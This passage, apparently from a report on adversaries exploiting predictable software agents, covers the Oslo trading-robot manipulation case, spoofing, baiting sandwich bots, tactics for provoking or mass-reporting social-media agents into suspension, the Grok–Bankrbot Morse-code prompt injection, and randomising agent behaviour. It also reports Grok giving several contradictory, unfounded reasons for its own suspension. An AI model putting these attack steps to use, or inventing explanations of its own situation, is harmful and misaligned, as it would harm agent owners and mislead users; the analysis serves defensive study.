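The average loss across the 104 attacks was about $27,000, and the largest was about $636,000. The jaredfromsubway drain took 2.7 times as much as all 104 attacks combined. That is nearly 300 times the average, so the famous case is a poor guide to the typical loss.

The study does not give a rate either. Its 36 victims are about half a per cent of the bots examined, but Yang and colleagues did not aim for a complete count and searched for only one recognisable pattern. Their search would have missed the jaredfromsubway drain because it covered only transactions sent to the bots, and the attacker sent the final withdrawal to its own contract.

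## Case report: the Oslo trading robot and the question of legality

People who set traps for trading bots on a blockchain usually use anonymous wallets, so courts have had few chances to decide whether exploiting a bot's predictable behavior is a crime. Norway's Supreme Court considered the question in 2012, in the case of two day traders who had made money from a broker's quoting robot on the Oslo stock exchange. The judgment, Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), is unusually good evidence of how the method worked because by then the two sides disagreed only about the law.

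The robot belonged to Timber Hill, a broker that specialised in automated trading. It was a market maker that followed pre-programmed rules and usually quoted prices for the same shares all day. The two traders, who did not know each other, each noticed from watching orders and trades that the robot moved its buy and sell prices after every trade, however few shares changed hands.

### Buying, pushing and selling back

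The traders first bought a fairly large block of shares at the robot's asking price. The robot raised both its bid and asking prices, and the traders learned from the trade confirmation that they were dealing with Timber Hill. Next they bought a few shares at the new asking price, far fewer than the robot was offering. The robot withdrew the rest of its offer and raised both prices again. The traders repeated these small purchases until the robot was bidding well above what they had paid for the block, then sold all their shares back to it.

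Suppose the robot offers to buy shares at 99.80 kroner and sell them at 100.20, trades up to 1,000 shares at a time, and moves both prices by 0.20 kroner after each trade.

| Trader's action | Price | Robot's bid and ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 1,000 shares | 100.20 | 100.00 and 100.40 |
| Buys 10 shares | 100.40 | 100.20 and 100.60 |
| Buys 10 shares, four more times | 100.60 to 101.20 | 101.00 and 101.40 |
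| Sells 1,000 shares | 101.00 | 100.80 and 101.20 |
| Sells 50 shares | 100.80 | 100.60 and 101.00 |

The trader pays 105,240 kroner in total and gets back 106,040, a profit of 800 before commission. The five small purchases cost 5,040 kroner, and those 50 shares later sell for the same amount, so raising the robot's bid by one krone costs the trader nothing. Without the small purchases, the trader would have sold the block at 100.00 and lost 200 kroner.

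The method worked because the robot did not adjust its price moves for the size of each trade. If it had moved its prices by 0.20 for every 1,000 shares, the small purchases would have raised its bid by only 0.01, and the trader would have lost about 220 kroner. The real traders also used the method in reverse, selling a block, pushing the price down with small sales and buying the block back for less.

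Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances between November 2007 and March 2008, which brought in 243,000 kroner before commission. They charged the other with 30 instances between January and March 2008, which brought in 156,442 kroner. The averages, about 5,800 and 5,200 kroner per instance, include a few instances in which the traders lost money.

The method worked because few other people traded these shares. In a busier market, someone else might have offered shares at 100.50 while the robot was asking 101.00. The trader's next small purchase would then have gone to that seller and left the robot's prices unchanged. Someone might also have noticed the robot's bid of 101.00 and sold to it first, which would have cut the price for the trader's block to 100.80. The traders had to be quick, before anyone else stepped in, and often finished the sequence within a few minutes.

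### Five judges agreed that it was manipulation

The exchange's surveillance system raised several alarms, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares. A district court convicted both traders in 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days. An appeals court acquitted them in 2011. On 2 May 2012, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

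Norway's ban on market manipulation followed an EU directive from 2003. The ban covered trades that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and trades that secure an abnormal or artificial price. All five judges held that the traders' conduct fit both descriptions.

Justice Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, acknowledged that many people buy shares only to profit from short-term price swings. The Oslo traders differed because they made their small purchases to create the swing. The prices were artificial because they came from the robot's automatic response rather than ordinary supply and demand. They lasted only minutes, but the EU's highest court had ruled in 2011 that an artificial price needs no minimum duration. In that case, a trader held a share at 73 euros for one second and bought 4,350 shares before the price settled at about 80.

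### Why three of them acquitted

The ban's literal wording also covers ordinary trading. An investor who splits a large order into small ones to hide its size gives a misleading signal about demand, but lawmakers clearly did not intend to punish that. The judges therefore recognised an unwritten exception for conduct that fits the wording but does not deserve punishment. Webster mainly considered how the market regarded the conduct and whether it had harmed or could have harmed the market.

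Webster counted it against the traders that they clearly intended to manipulate the price, and found no respectable purpose for doing so. But expert witnesses and other market participants considered the method generally acceptable. The trades were real, the traders acted openly and gave no false information, and the price rose because of how Timber Hill had programmed its robot. Webster also thought the method had helped the market by removing an inefficiency, since Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way. The change took time, as the charges cover more than four months.

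Webster considered the harm small because the traders were small and the price swings brief. The traders also left most of the robot's offer unsold each time, so others had no reason to think that the shares were too cheap. This is hard to reconcile with Webster's earlier statement in the same opinion that the activity could have led others to believe there was special interest in the shares.

Webster's most widely applicable argument was that a firm may sensibly choose a simple program and accept that rational opponents will sometimes profit from it, because a better program might cost more than the losses. Webster was uneasy about using criminal penalties to limit how other investors may adapt to a pre-programmed pattern. The same reasoning would apply to many of today's trading agents, but it was one consideration among several, and Webster acquitted only with doubt.

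### The dissent

Justice Tønder, joined by one other judge, saw no legitimate reason for the trades. Earlier Norwegian guidance had allowed some trades that affect prices, such as those that stabilise a share's price during a new issue, but these had a purpose beyond profiting from the price change. The Oslo traders had created artificial prices only to profit from them.

Tønder also rejected the comparison with exploiting a bad human trader. A person who traded like the robot would soon notice the steady losses and stop, whereas a faulty program carries on until the people responsible for it discover the fault. This is why the traders could continue for months. If the traders had wanted to expose the weakness, they could have reported it to the financial regulator and asked whether they could keep using it.

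This distinction is strongest for an agent with fixed rules and no supervision, and weaker for one that learns from its losses or that its owner has set to stop after a certain loss. Owners also decide how closely to watch their agents, and the majority saw less reason to protect owners from the results of such decisions.

The judges also disagreed about harm. Tønder considered the repeated false prices harmful in themselves, whether or not anyone except Timber Hill had lost money. The head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR Markets had contacted the exchange several times, and the price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's derivatives. The small sums did not help the traders' case, since they had used the method repeatedly as a business. Tønder gave little weight to the brokers' tolerance of the method because the regulator had not approved it.

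### The EU rules that followed

In 2014 the EU replaced the 2003 directive with *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which is still in force. The regulation keeps both descriptions that the Oslo traders' conduct met. It also keeps much the same stated exception, which requires both a legitimate reason and a market practice that the regulator has accepted.

The regulation adds a list of conduct that counts as manipulation. One item covers orders, including those from algorithms, that create a misleading signal, "in particular by entering orders to initiate or exacerbate a trend". The small purchases in Oslo fit this description well. In 2012, a quick price change followed by a reversal was only one factor for the judges to weigh, so a prosecutor would probably have a stronger case today. It is unclear from the text whether a court could still acquit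 under an unwritten exception.

The regulation also bans spreading false information about a share, online or elsewhere, if the person knew or should have known it was false. Someone who plants a fake news story to mislead trading agents would normally fall under this ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers corrupting data that only machines read. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch market regulator AFM, proposes that the ban's reference to "any other behaviour" may need a new interpretation to cover such data when it moves prices.

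The adversary may be an agent too, like the learning trader in Byrd's simulation, which nobody had told to mislead anyone. The AFM holds that firms remain fully accountable for what their systems do. It recommends that every agent able to place orders be linked to a named person or company, and that any agents created by that agent inherit its regulatory status.

### Spoofing an algorithm

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade, so that others see supply or demand that does not exist. An algorithm that sets its prices by comparing buy and sell orders is an obvious target. Suppose a market-making agent raises its bid by 0.10 kroner whenever buy orders outnumber sell orders by three to one. An adversary who wants to sell 5,000 shares first places an order to buy 50,000, slightly below the best price. The agent raises its bid, and the adversary sells to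 it and then cancels the large order. The adversary gains 500 kroner, at the risk that somebody fills the large order before it is cancelled.

The Oslo majority's reasoning would not help a spoofer much. The Oslo traders bought real shares from the robot and could lose money on them, whereas a spoofer places a large order without wanting it to trade. The EU's list of manipulative conduct explicitly includes cancelling and changing orders. The cancelled buy orders in the POPCAT attack look similar, though they were for a crypto token instead of a share.

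The United States made spoofing in futures markets a specific offence in 2010. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted of it, used a program that placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

Honest market makers also cancel many orders, because they update their quotes when prices change, so prosecutors have to prove that the trader intended to cancel from the start. Coscia's programmer testified about what the program was meant to do. An agent that learned to spoof by trial and error might never have been instructed to do so, which would make its owner's intention much harder to prove.

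### Baiting sandwich bots

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from sandwich bots on Ethereum in roughly 12 seconds. They placed eight bait transactions that looked like purchases worth attacking, and the bots responded with their usual sandwich attacks.

Normally this is fairly safe for a bot, because its trades and the victim's are bundled so that they go through in order or not at all. The validator, which proposes the next block, also commits to the block before seeing its contents. The brothers got around this by running their own validators. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that their validator signed a summary of the block with two important fields set to zero. The relay, a service that passes blocks from the firms that build them to validators, did not check those fields and released the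 contents too early.

The prosecution argued that the brothers could then replace the bait purchases with sales, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*. This left the bots with tokens they could no longer sell at a profit. In an example from the trial, a bot exchanged $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25. The bait worked because the bots responded predictably, but the brothers also needed the relay's bug to take the money.

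Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. ForkLog reported that jurors repeatedly asked during the trial what terms such as "misleading" meant. The jurors deliberated for three days without reaching a unanimous verdict, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025).

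On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted both brothers of all charges. According to the Reuters report *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* in The Jerusalem Post, prosecutors had failed to prove a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that matters to the person or system receiving it. Clarke has closed the case, and there will be no retrial.

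Prosecutors had alleged two deceptions. The first was the bait, in which the brothers offered purchases and then switched them to sales. The defence replied that a proposed transaction contains no promise about the order in which trades will happen, and Clarke found no misrepresentation in the transactions. The second was the false data in the block summary, which Clarke found "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient" because the relay never checked it.

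Clarke also noted that the brothers had not traded on a regulated market with rules against such conduct, and described Ethereum as a highly adversarial environment "with no terms of use". In Oslo, by contrast, the judges applied a ban on manipulation that did not depend on anyone lying. A strategy that is not wire fraud on Ethereum could therefore still be illegal manipulation on a stock exchange.

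The ruling does not make such attacks legal in general. Clarke wrote that the question was not whether the conduct was right or moral, or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not used. In October 2026, another Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a man of fraud and money laundering for stealing more than $53 million from a crypto exchange, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*.

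Clarke's reasoning about the block summary may also do little to help an adversary whose false statement changes an agent's behavior. A court could see a stronger case for fraud in a fake message that persuades a language-model agent to pay, or in the falsely named tokens that helped drain the jaredfromsubway bot in 2026.

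## Social agents provoked, reported and suspended

An adversary can seriously harm an agent without taking its money. An agent that posts on a social network is useful only while it has an account, so an adversary may try to get it deplatformed, meaning that its account is suspended, removed or restricted.

To get an agent suspended, an adversary has to exploit two predictable rules together. One is the agent's reply rule, such as "answer everyone who mentions the account", and the other is the platform's enforcement rule, such as "lock any account that posts the same text many times". The adversary sends messages that lead the agent to break the platform's rule.

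The attack can succeed even if the agent rarely responds to provocation with a forbidden post and the platform rarely suspends accounts for such posts. Suppose the agent posts something forbidden after one provocation in 50, and the platform suspends an account for one such post in ten. Each attempt then has a 1 in 500 chance of success. An adversary who makes 1,000 attempts has about an 86 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent and the owner doesn't step in. Posting costs little or nothing, so the adversary may be able to afford that many.

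The agent's owner generally bears the penalty. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, make users "ultimately responsible" for what their accounts and authorised applications do, and contain no exception for provoked agents.

### Four routes

The adversary gets the agent to post forbidden content, such as abuse, threats or someone's private details. A language model will refuse most crude requests, so the adversary may disguise the text, for example by asking the agent to translate it or finish a rhyme. A scripted agent can be easier to exploit. If it greets people by name, it will post any slur someone uses as a display name. X recommends that automated accounts filter for sensitive language in handles and display names as well as in posts.

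**Near-identical replies.** The adversary asks the same thing many times, and the agent gives much the same answer each time. X's *Authenticity* (2025), a policy on spam and fake accounts, forbids repeatedly posting "identical or nearly identical posts" and sending unsolicited replies in bulk.

**False reports.** The adversary files many false complaints, or gets others to file them. If the platform gives weight to the number of complaints, this can work whatever the agent posts, though a borderline post makes the complaints more believable. The same policy bans submitting false or duplicate reports in large numbers and encouraging others to misuse reports to get an account restricted.

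**Undeclared automation.** X requires automated accounts to carry an "Automated" label, name their operator and link to an account that a person manages. An agent that replies using AI also needs X's written approval in advance. An adversary who suspects that an account is secretly automated can mention it at odd hours and check whether it always replies within seconds. If the adversary then reports the account for undeclared automation, the report may be true. Owners can prevent this by declaring the agent, but adversaries can then use the label to identify accounts that respond automatically.

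### An agent that answers every mention

Suppose a shop runs an agent that sends one reply to everyone who mentions it. X allows an unverified account 200 replies a day, with smaller limits for each half-hour. X does not publish the half-hourly limits, but an even split would allow about four replies each.

Five hostile mentions at the start of every half-hour, or 240 a day, would then use up the agent's replies before most customers had written. An unverified account may make 50 original posts and 200 replies a day, so in principle one hostile account is enough. According to X's *変更履歴*, its Japanese developer changelog, a reply to someone who has called on the agent costs the agent's owner one cent. The owner would pay about $2 a day to answer the adversary instead of customers.

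This silences the agent but does not get it suspended. An account that reaches the limit receives an error message and can post again later.

The agent risks suspension if its replies are too similar. If all the hostile mentions complain about a late parcel, the agent will post up to 200 versions of "Sorry about that, please send us your order number". A filter that compares only the replies would detect the repetition that X's policy forbids, but a reviewer who also read the mentions would see that somebody had requested every reply, which X's automation rules allow. The adversary could weaken this defence by deleting the mentions afterwards. The replies would then look unsolicited to other users, although X may still have a record of the mentions.

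X does not publish how many similar replies trigger action, so an adversary would have to find the number by experimenting with other accounts. Penalties range from reduced visibility to permanent suspension, and X usually treats a first offence more leniently. But even a mild penalty can stop an unmonitored agent from posting, because X may lock an account until its user solves a puzzle or gives a phone number, and the agent would stay silent until its owner noticed.

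Capping the agent's replies to each account makes the attack much harder. If the cap is two a day, one hostile account can use up only two of the agent's 200 replies. X lets one person run up to ten accounts, so an adversary who keeps to that limit can use up 20. Using up all 200 would take 100 accounts, which would give X a good reason to suspend the adversary. Varying the timing and choice of replies can also help.

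Adversaries could also exploit X's opt-out rule, which requires an automated account to stop replying to anyone who asks it to. X suggests detecting common phrases such as "stop". An adversary could instead write "I'd prefer silence from now on", wait for a scripted agent to reply anyway, and report it for a real violation. A language model would be more likely to understand the request.

### Tay

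Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft executive, wrote shortly afterwards that a coordinated attack by some users had exploited a vulnerability.

Users dictated racist slogans to Tay, which is strong evidence of hostile intent. It is less clear that they wanted Tay removed, since many may only have wanted to see what it would post. The case also shows only half of the mechanism, because users exploited Tay's reply rule but not Twitter's enforcement rule. Microsoft took the bot down itself. Tay is also a poor guide to current agents, which run on far more capable models and do not usually learn directly from strangers' posts.

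### A payment order in Morse code

The strongest evidence of hostile intent comes from a case in which the agent lost tokens but kept its account. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers users who mention it on X. Bankrbot, an agent made by Bankr, sends and trades tokens when people post instructions to it in ordinary language. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and had created one for Grok's.

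On 4 May 2026, someone posted a message on X that contained Morse code. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok reportedly translated it in a public reply. The translation was an instruction to Bankrbot to send tokens, and it included the tag that Bankrbot responds to. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, then worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000.

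The attacker had apparently prepared for this. Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token that gave the wallet wider transfer privileges. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* records a report that the attacker had sent the token there, while CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker had found it in the wallet. The original post is gone, so its exact wording is uncertain.

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) classes the event as prompt injection. The attack was also steering, because it relied on two predictable responses. Grok translates text when asked, and Bankrbot obeys a properly worded command from an account that has a wallet. Each response is useful to ordinary users, and the loss came from connecting them. Bankr's developer said that an earlier version of Bankrbot ignored Grok's replies to prevent such attacks, but that the block was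 missing after a rewrite. Bankr has since added a stronger block.

The developer also said that 80 per cent of the funds had come back, with the rest still under discussion. The attack was still deliberate, since the payment order was hidden in Morse code. The same trick might be used to get an agent suspended. An agent that decodes a hidden payment order and posts it in plain English might do the same with a hidden threat, which would then appear under the agent's name.

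### Grok's suspension

X briefly suspended Grok's account on 11 August 2025. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reports that X gave no official explanation. Musk, who owns X, called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said Grok did not know the reason for it.

Grok nevertheless gave users several reasons for the suspension. It told some that X had suspended it for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza, and others that the cause was a technical bug or user reports about its answers. Its explanation also varied by language. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM found a French post in which Grok blamed statistics on homicide and race that "got mass-reported", and an English one in which it blamed answers seen as antisemitic. A Portuguese post mentioned "bugs or mass reports".

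These posts are very weak evidence. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, and nothing in the reporting suggests that Grok could see X's enforcement records. Musk had an interest in playing the matter down, but he could at least have asked the staff responsible. BOOM concluded that the cause might have been policy enforcement, mass reporting, a glitch or some combination.

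There is therefore no good evidence that an adversary caused the suspension. If Musk was right about the error, the case is still somewhat relevant to the risk, because it means X can suspend a prominent account by mistake, even one belonging to Musk's own AI company. An ordinary agent's owner would probably find it harder to get such a mistake corrected within a day.

### Suspensions that platforms began themselves

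Platforms also remove agents for their own reasons, and outsiders can find it hard to tell these removals from ones that adversaries provoked. In June 2025, X suspended a group of accounts connected with crypto trading and memecoins, including the account of ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents. The Defiant's *X Suspends Dozens of Memecoin Accounts, Including Pumpfun’s* reports that X did not respond to questions and that people in the industry suspected misuse of livestreams or X's API. According to ForkLog, other users blamed mass complaints, but this was speculation.

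ElizaOS's developer, Eliza Labs, offered a different explanation when it sued X that August. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk’s X over alleged anticompetitive actions* (2025), the company alleged that X had obtained technical information from it, launched copycat products and suspended the accounts of the company and its founder. It also alleged that, in the weeks before the suspension, X had pressed it to buy a $50,000-a-month licence and it had declined.

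If that version of events is true, the platform was the adversary, because it stood to gain from a competitor's removal. It would not have needed to predict the agents' behavior, since it could suspend their accounts at any time. But no court decided whether that version is true. MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* reports that the two sides agreed to drop all claims. In December 2025, a federal court in Texas granted Eliza Labs' own request to dismiss the case with prejudice, which means the company cannot bring the same claims again, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025).

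X's measures in 2026 were openly aimed at automated accounts in general. On 22 February its head of product, Nikita Bier, promised new ways to detect and remove bots, as Social Media Today reported. The next day X restricted replies sent through its programming interface, so a program can now reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned the program's account or quoted one of its posts. Cubbins (2026) reports that the restriction covers the free and standard paid plans but not large enterprise customers or public utility apps, and that people can still reply by hand.

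The restriction stops agents on these plans from sending the unsolicited replies that used to get accounts suspended, but it doesn't prevent provocation. An adversary who mentions the agent gives it permission to reply, and can then provoke it into posting forbidden content or the same answer for the hundredth time. Provocateurs may even make up a larger share of the people an agent talks to, now that it can't approach anyone uninvited.

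Volunteer Wikipedia editors banned an agent called Tom that had been writing articles. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that the agent then published several blog posts about the ban. In one, it complained that editors had "interrogated" it about whether it was real enough to have chosen its own topics. An adversary trying to expose undeclared automation would use much the same method. But the editors were enforcing their site's rules, and there is no sign that anyone set out to harm the agent or gained from its removal.

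### How often do people abuse reports?

The evidence for taking false reports seriously comes mainly from studies of human users. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023) cites a study of fans of Chinese celebrities who publicly coordinated reports against critical posts on the social network Weibo, and research on gamers who reported teammates for playing badly. In both cases, people reported conduct that they disliked but that did not necessarily break a rule.

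Zhang and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had recently reported posts. Most hoped to keep online spaces clean for everyone and knew little about how platforms judge reports. The interviews are much more informative about ordinary users' motives than about abuse, because someone who files false reports for revenge is unlikely to volunteer for a study of reporting.

In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) ran an experiment with 2,936 people in the United States. Each person reported a post using one of 54 versions of a reporting form, then rated how fair the process seemed. Participants wanted platforms to stop people from using false reports to take down acceptable posts. The experiment measured opinions of the form and did not test whether false reports succeed.

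Platform data are more reassuring. Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues (2015), in *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*, analysed 10 million abuse reports from the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers in 2012 and 2013. Users could file unlimited reports and faced no penalty for false ones, but human inspectors checked each report before deleting anything. The number of reports users received about their questions correlated at 0.90 with the number inspectors upheld, and for answers the correlation was 0.87. Kayes and colleagues conclude that people generally did not abuse the reporting system.

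The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If inspectors had rejected half of every user's reports, the correlation would still have been 1. A high correlation shows that the share of valid reports was similar across users, not that the share was high. A few dozen campaigns against particular people would also hardly affect a correlation across 1.5 million users, and a false report that fooled an inspector would count as valid.

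The study's figures on suspensions are more useful for judging the risk:

| Users of Yahoo Answers | Share suspended |
|---|---|
| All active users | about 9% |
| Users with at least one report | 16% |
| Users with no reports | about 5% |
| The 1% with the most reports | 52–54% |

The figure for users with no reports follows from the others, since these users made up about 68 per cent of active users and 40 per cent of those suspended. Users with reports were about three times as likely as the rest to lose their accounts, presumably mainly because they had broken the rules more often. Nearly half of the most-reported users kept their accounts. Some of them were simply very active and had contributed many good answers.

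So a large number of reports did not automatically lead to suspension on that site. An adversary would also have had to get false reports past a human inspector. A platform that lets software act on reports before a person reads them could be much easier to fool. X does not explain in its published policies how much weight it gives to the number of reports.

Adversaries may be able to fake signals other than reports. *I Was Targeted by a Hostile Crypto Spambot Swarm* describes dozens of bots that replied to the journalist Overton's posts on X and then immediately blocked the account. Another victim suggested that mass blocking leads X's ranking system to show an account's posts to fewer people. An expert on propaganda considered this explanation sound, and Overton's likes and reposts did fall, though one account's engagement can fall for many reasons. A blockchain specialist thought ordinary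 spam was more likely, and Overton concedes that the intent is unclear. If the explanation is right, the method would work on an agent as well as on a person, and no change to the agent's replies would prevent it.

### What a controlled test would need

People are known to file false reports together and to provoke chatbots, but how often either leads a platform to suspend an agent has not been established. None of the studies above provoked or falsely reported randomly selected accounts and then counted the suspensions.

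Researchers could set up 200 similar agents, send hostile messages to half of them and ordinary messages to the rest, and compare how many accounts in each group are still active after a month. A second experiment could replace the hostile messages with false reports. The comparison group matters because platforms suspend many automated accounts anyway. If 20 of the provoked agents and 15 of the others lost their accounts, provocation would explain few of the losses, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

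Researchers could not run the second experiment on X without X's consent, because X's policy forbids false reports in bulk. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, might be a more convenient place to study which messages reliably provoke forbidden or repetitive replies, since researchers could supply both the agents and the provocateurs. They would learn much less there about suspensions on other platforms, because those also depend on each platform's enforcement rule.

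## Randomising an agent's behaviour without losing its usefulness

An agent that varies its replies and trades is harder to provoke into repeating itself and harder to trade against. But variation reduces the agent's reward whenever the alternatives are worse than its usual choice. The owner has to decide which actions to vary and how much reward to give up, and also needs a reliable source of random numbers, because language models are bad at choosing at random.

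### Maximum randomness above a reward floor

In *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues (2006) looked for the most random behaviour that still earns an acceptable reward. Their examples were surveillance drones and security inspections, where the owner may not know who is watching or what the watcher wants. As a worst case, they assumed that the adversary knows the agent's situation and the probability of each action, but not which action will be drawn next.

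They measured randomness by entropy. If an agent chooses action *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

H is 0 for an agent that always does the same thing and 1 for an even choice between two actions. The design problem is to make H as large as possible while keeping the average reward, Σ *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ, at or above a set minimum.

Suppose action A earns 10 and action B earns 8. An agent that chooses A with probability *p* earns 8 + 2*p* on average. If it must average at least 9.5, it has to choose A at least 75 per cent of the time, and the most random strategy allowed has 0.81 bits of entropy. A minimum of 9 allows an even mix, which has 1 bit. Lowering the minimum further adds no randomness, because 1 bit is the most that a choice between two actions can have.

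In a longer task, each action also affects which situations the agent meets later. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore add up the entropy over all situations, weighted by how often the agent reaches each one. No known method is guaranteed to maximise this sum quickly, so they offer two faster approximations:

- **CRLP** finds the best-paid strategy and blends it with a uniformly random one. The random strategy gets a weight of β = (E* − E_min) / (E* − Ē), where E* is the reward of the best strategy, E_min is the floor and Ē is the reward of the random strategy. In the example, β = (10 − 9.5) / (10 − 9) = 0.5. Half "always A" and half "even mix" gives A 75 per cent of the time, as before.
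- **BRLP** requires every action in every situation to have at least a fraction β of its probability under the random strategy. It finds the best-paid strategy that satisfies this, then adjusts β by repeated halving until the reward meets the floor.

In ten simulated drone tasks, maximising entropy directly gave only about 10 per cent more entropy than BRLP and took about seven times as long. CRLP was four times as fast as BRLP but gave about 18 per cent less entropy. Making the drones as random as possible cut their reward by about half, which few owners would accept.

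Higher entropy makes an agent's actions harder to guess. Paruchuri and colleagues count how many yes-or-no questions an adversary needs to identify the agent's action, asking about the most likely action first. If a drone flies in each of four directions equally often, the average is 2.25 questions. If it flies in one direction 85 per cent of the time and in each of the others 5 per cent, the average is 1.25.

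Teams of agents are harder to randomise, because agents that make random choices independently may interfere with each other. For example, an owner's buying agent might trade with the same owner's selling agent, which could trigger a self-matching alert. The agents can avoid this by using a shared, secret stream of random numbers to coordinate their choices.

### Why entropy is not safety

Entropy doesn't measure how much an opponent gains from a correct guess. Suppose the agent loses 3 when the opponent correctly guesses A, and 1 when the opponent correctly guesses B. The opponent knows the probability of each choice and guesses the one that gives the agent the larger expected loss.

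| Chance of A | Entropy (bits) | Reward if nobody anticipates it | Worst average loss | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 9.5 | 2.25 | 7.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 9 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 8.5 | 0.75 | 7.75 |
| 0% | 0 | 8 | 1 | 7 |

The even mix has the most entropy but can lose 1.5 a round, while choosing A a quarter of the time loses at most 0.75. Choosing A three-quarters of the time has the same entropy as choosing it a quarter of the time, but can lose 2.25 a round.

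Minimax mixing sets the probabilities so that the worst loss is as small as possible. If only losses matter, each action's probability should be inversely proportional to the loss when the opponent anticipates it. Here that loss is three times as large for A as for B, so the agent should choose A 25 per cent of the time and B 75 per cent, and the opponent does equally well whichever it guesses. If rewards matter too, the owner maximises the average reward minus the worst loss, which here gives the same mix.

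A reward floor of 9.5 would rule out this mix, because the floor applies to what the agent earns when nobody anticipates it. If an adversary anticipates the agent in fewer than two-thirds of rounds, always choosing A earns more than any mix, including the safest one. This assumes the adversary doesn't turn up more often once it notices how easy the agent is to exploit.

Minimax mixing requires an estimate of the costs, which Paruchuri's team assumed the owner did not have. For an owner who knows something about possible adversaries, *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2007) gives a method for choosing the mix that earns the most when adversaries observe it and respond. Even with the 2006 method, an owner who knows that an adversary cannot strike in some situations can drop the randomness there and keep the reward.

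A high-entropy agent can also reveal its goals. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proves that if an agent maximises entropy above a reward floor, an observer who knows its action frequencies can work out how it ranks every possible strategy, unless the floor is so low that the agent behaves completely at random. In the example with a floor of 9.5, the agent chooses A three times as often as B, which shows that A is the better action. In some of the paper's simulations, an observer could learn a strategy almost as good as the agent's best from ten recorded runs.

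The alternative keeps the floor but rewards the agent for visiting places that its best strategy would avoid, to mislead the observer. This hid the agent's preferences better than maximum entropy did. But the method maximises a fixed combination of real and false rewards, so it may involve very little randomness. An adversary could then misjudge the agent's preferences and still predict its next action from past behaviour.

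### Noise in informed trading

In some markets, deliberate noise costs a trader nothing on average. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) studies company insiders who know what a share is worth and must disclose each trade afterwards. If there are two rounds of trading and the insider's first order depends only on the share's value, disclosure reveals that value and leaves no profit for the second round. But if the market expects the insider to follow such a rule, the insider can place a misleading first order and profit from the market's mistake in the second round. No fixed rule can therefore last, and in equilibrium the insider adds random noise to the first order.

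*Kyle Meets Friedman*, by Yan, Yang and colleagues, gives a formula for the amount of deliberate noise in an insider's orders. The insider's order varies exactly as much as the combined orders of "noise traders", who trade for reasons unrelated to the share's value. With two rounds of trading, noise makes up half the variance of the insider's first order, so the first trade goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, for example selling a share that is about to rise. With five rounds, noise makes up 80 per cent of the first order's variance. The last order contains no noise because there is no later trade to protect.

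A wrong-way sale is likely to lose money at first, but it misleads the market and makes the second trade more profitable. In equilibrium the two effects cancel, so every possible first order leads to the same expected total profit. The insider still earns less than without disclosure.

An informed trader doesn't always need to add noise to its trades. *Kyle Meets Friedman* shows that traders who expect plenty of new private information should use what they have now. With two rounds of trading, the insider adds no noise if the information that arrives before the second round is at least as important as what came before the first. An agent that finds a new signal every hour therefore has less need to add noise than one that relies on a single discovery.

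Few trading agents have to disclose their orders, but other traders may detect them. In *Back-Running*, Yang and Zhu (2020) model fast traders who get an imprecise signal of informed investors' past orders and then trade in the same direction. The investors add noise to their orders if the signal is accurate enough. With ten fast traders, this happens even when the signal's typical error is about as large as the net orders of all the noise traders. A better signal can reduce the fast traders' profits, because the investors add more noise in response.

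In practice, an agent could vary the size, timing or speed of its orders. Yang and Zhu cite Sağlam's finding that large orders cost more to complete when traders split them into regular pieces at regular intervals. This is consistent with other traders detecting the pattern, although in Yang and Zhu's model the trader adds noise to the size of the order, not to how it is split.

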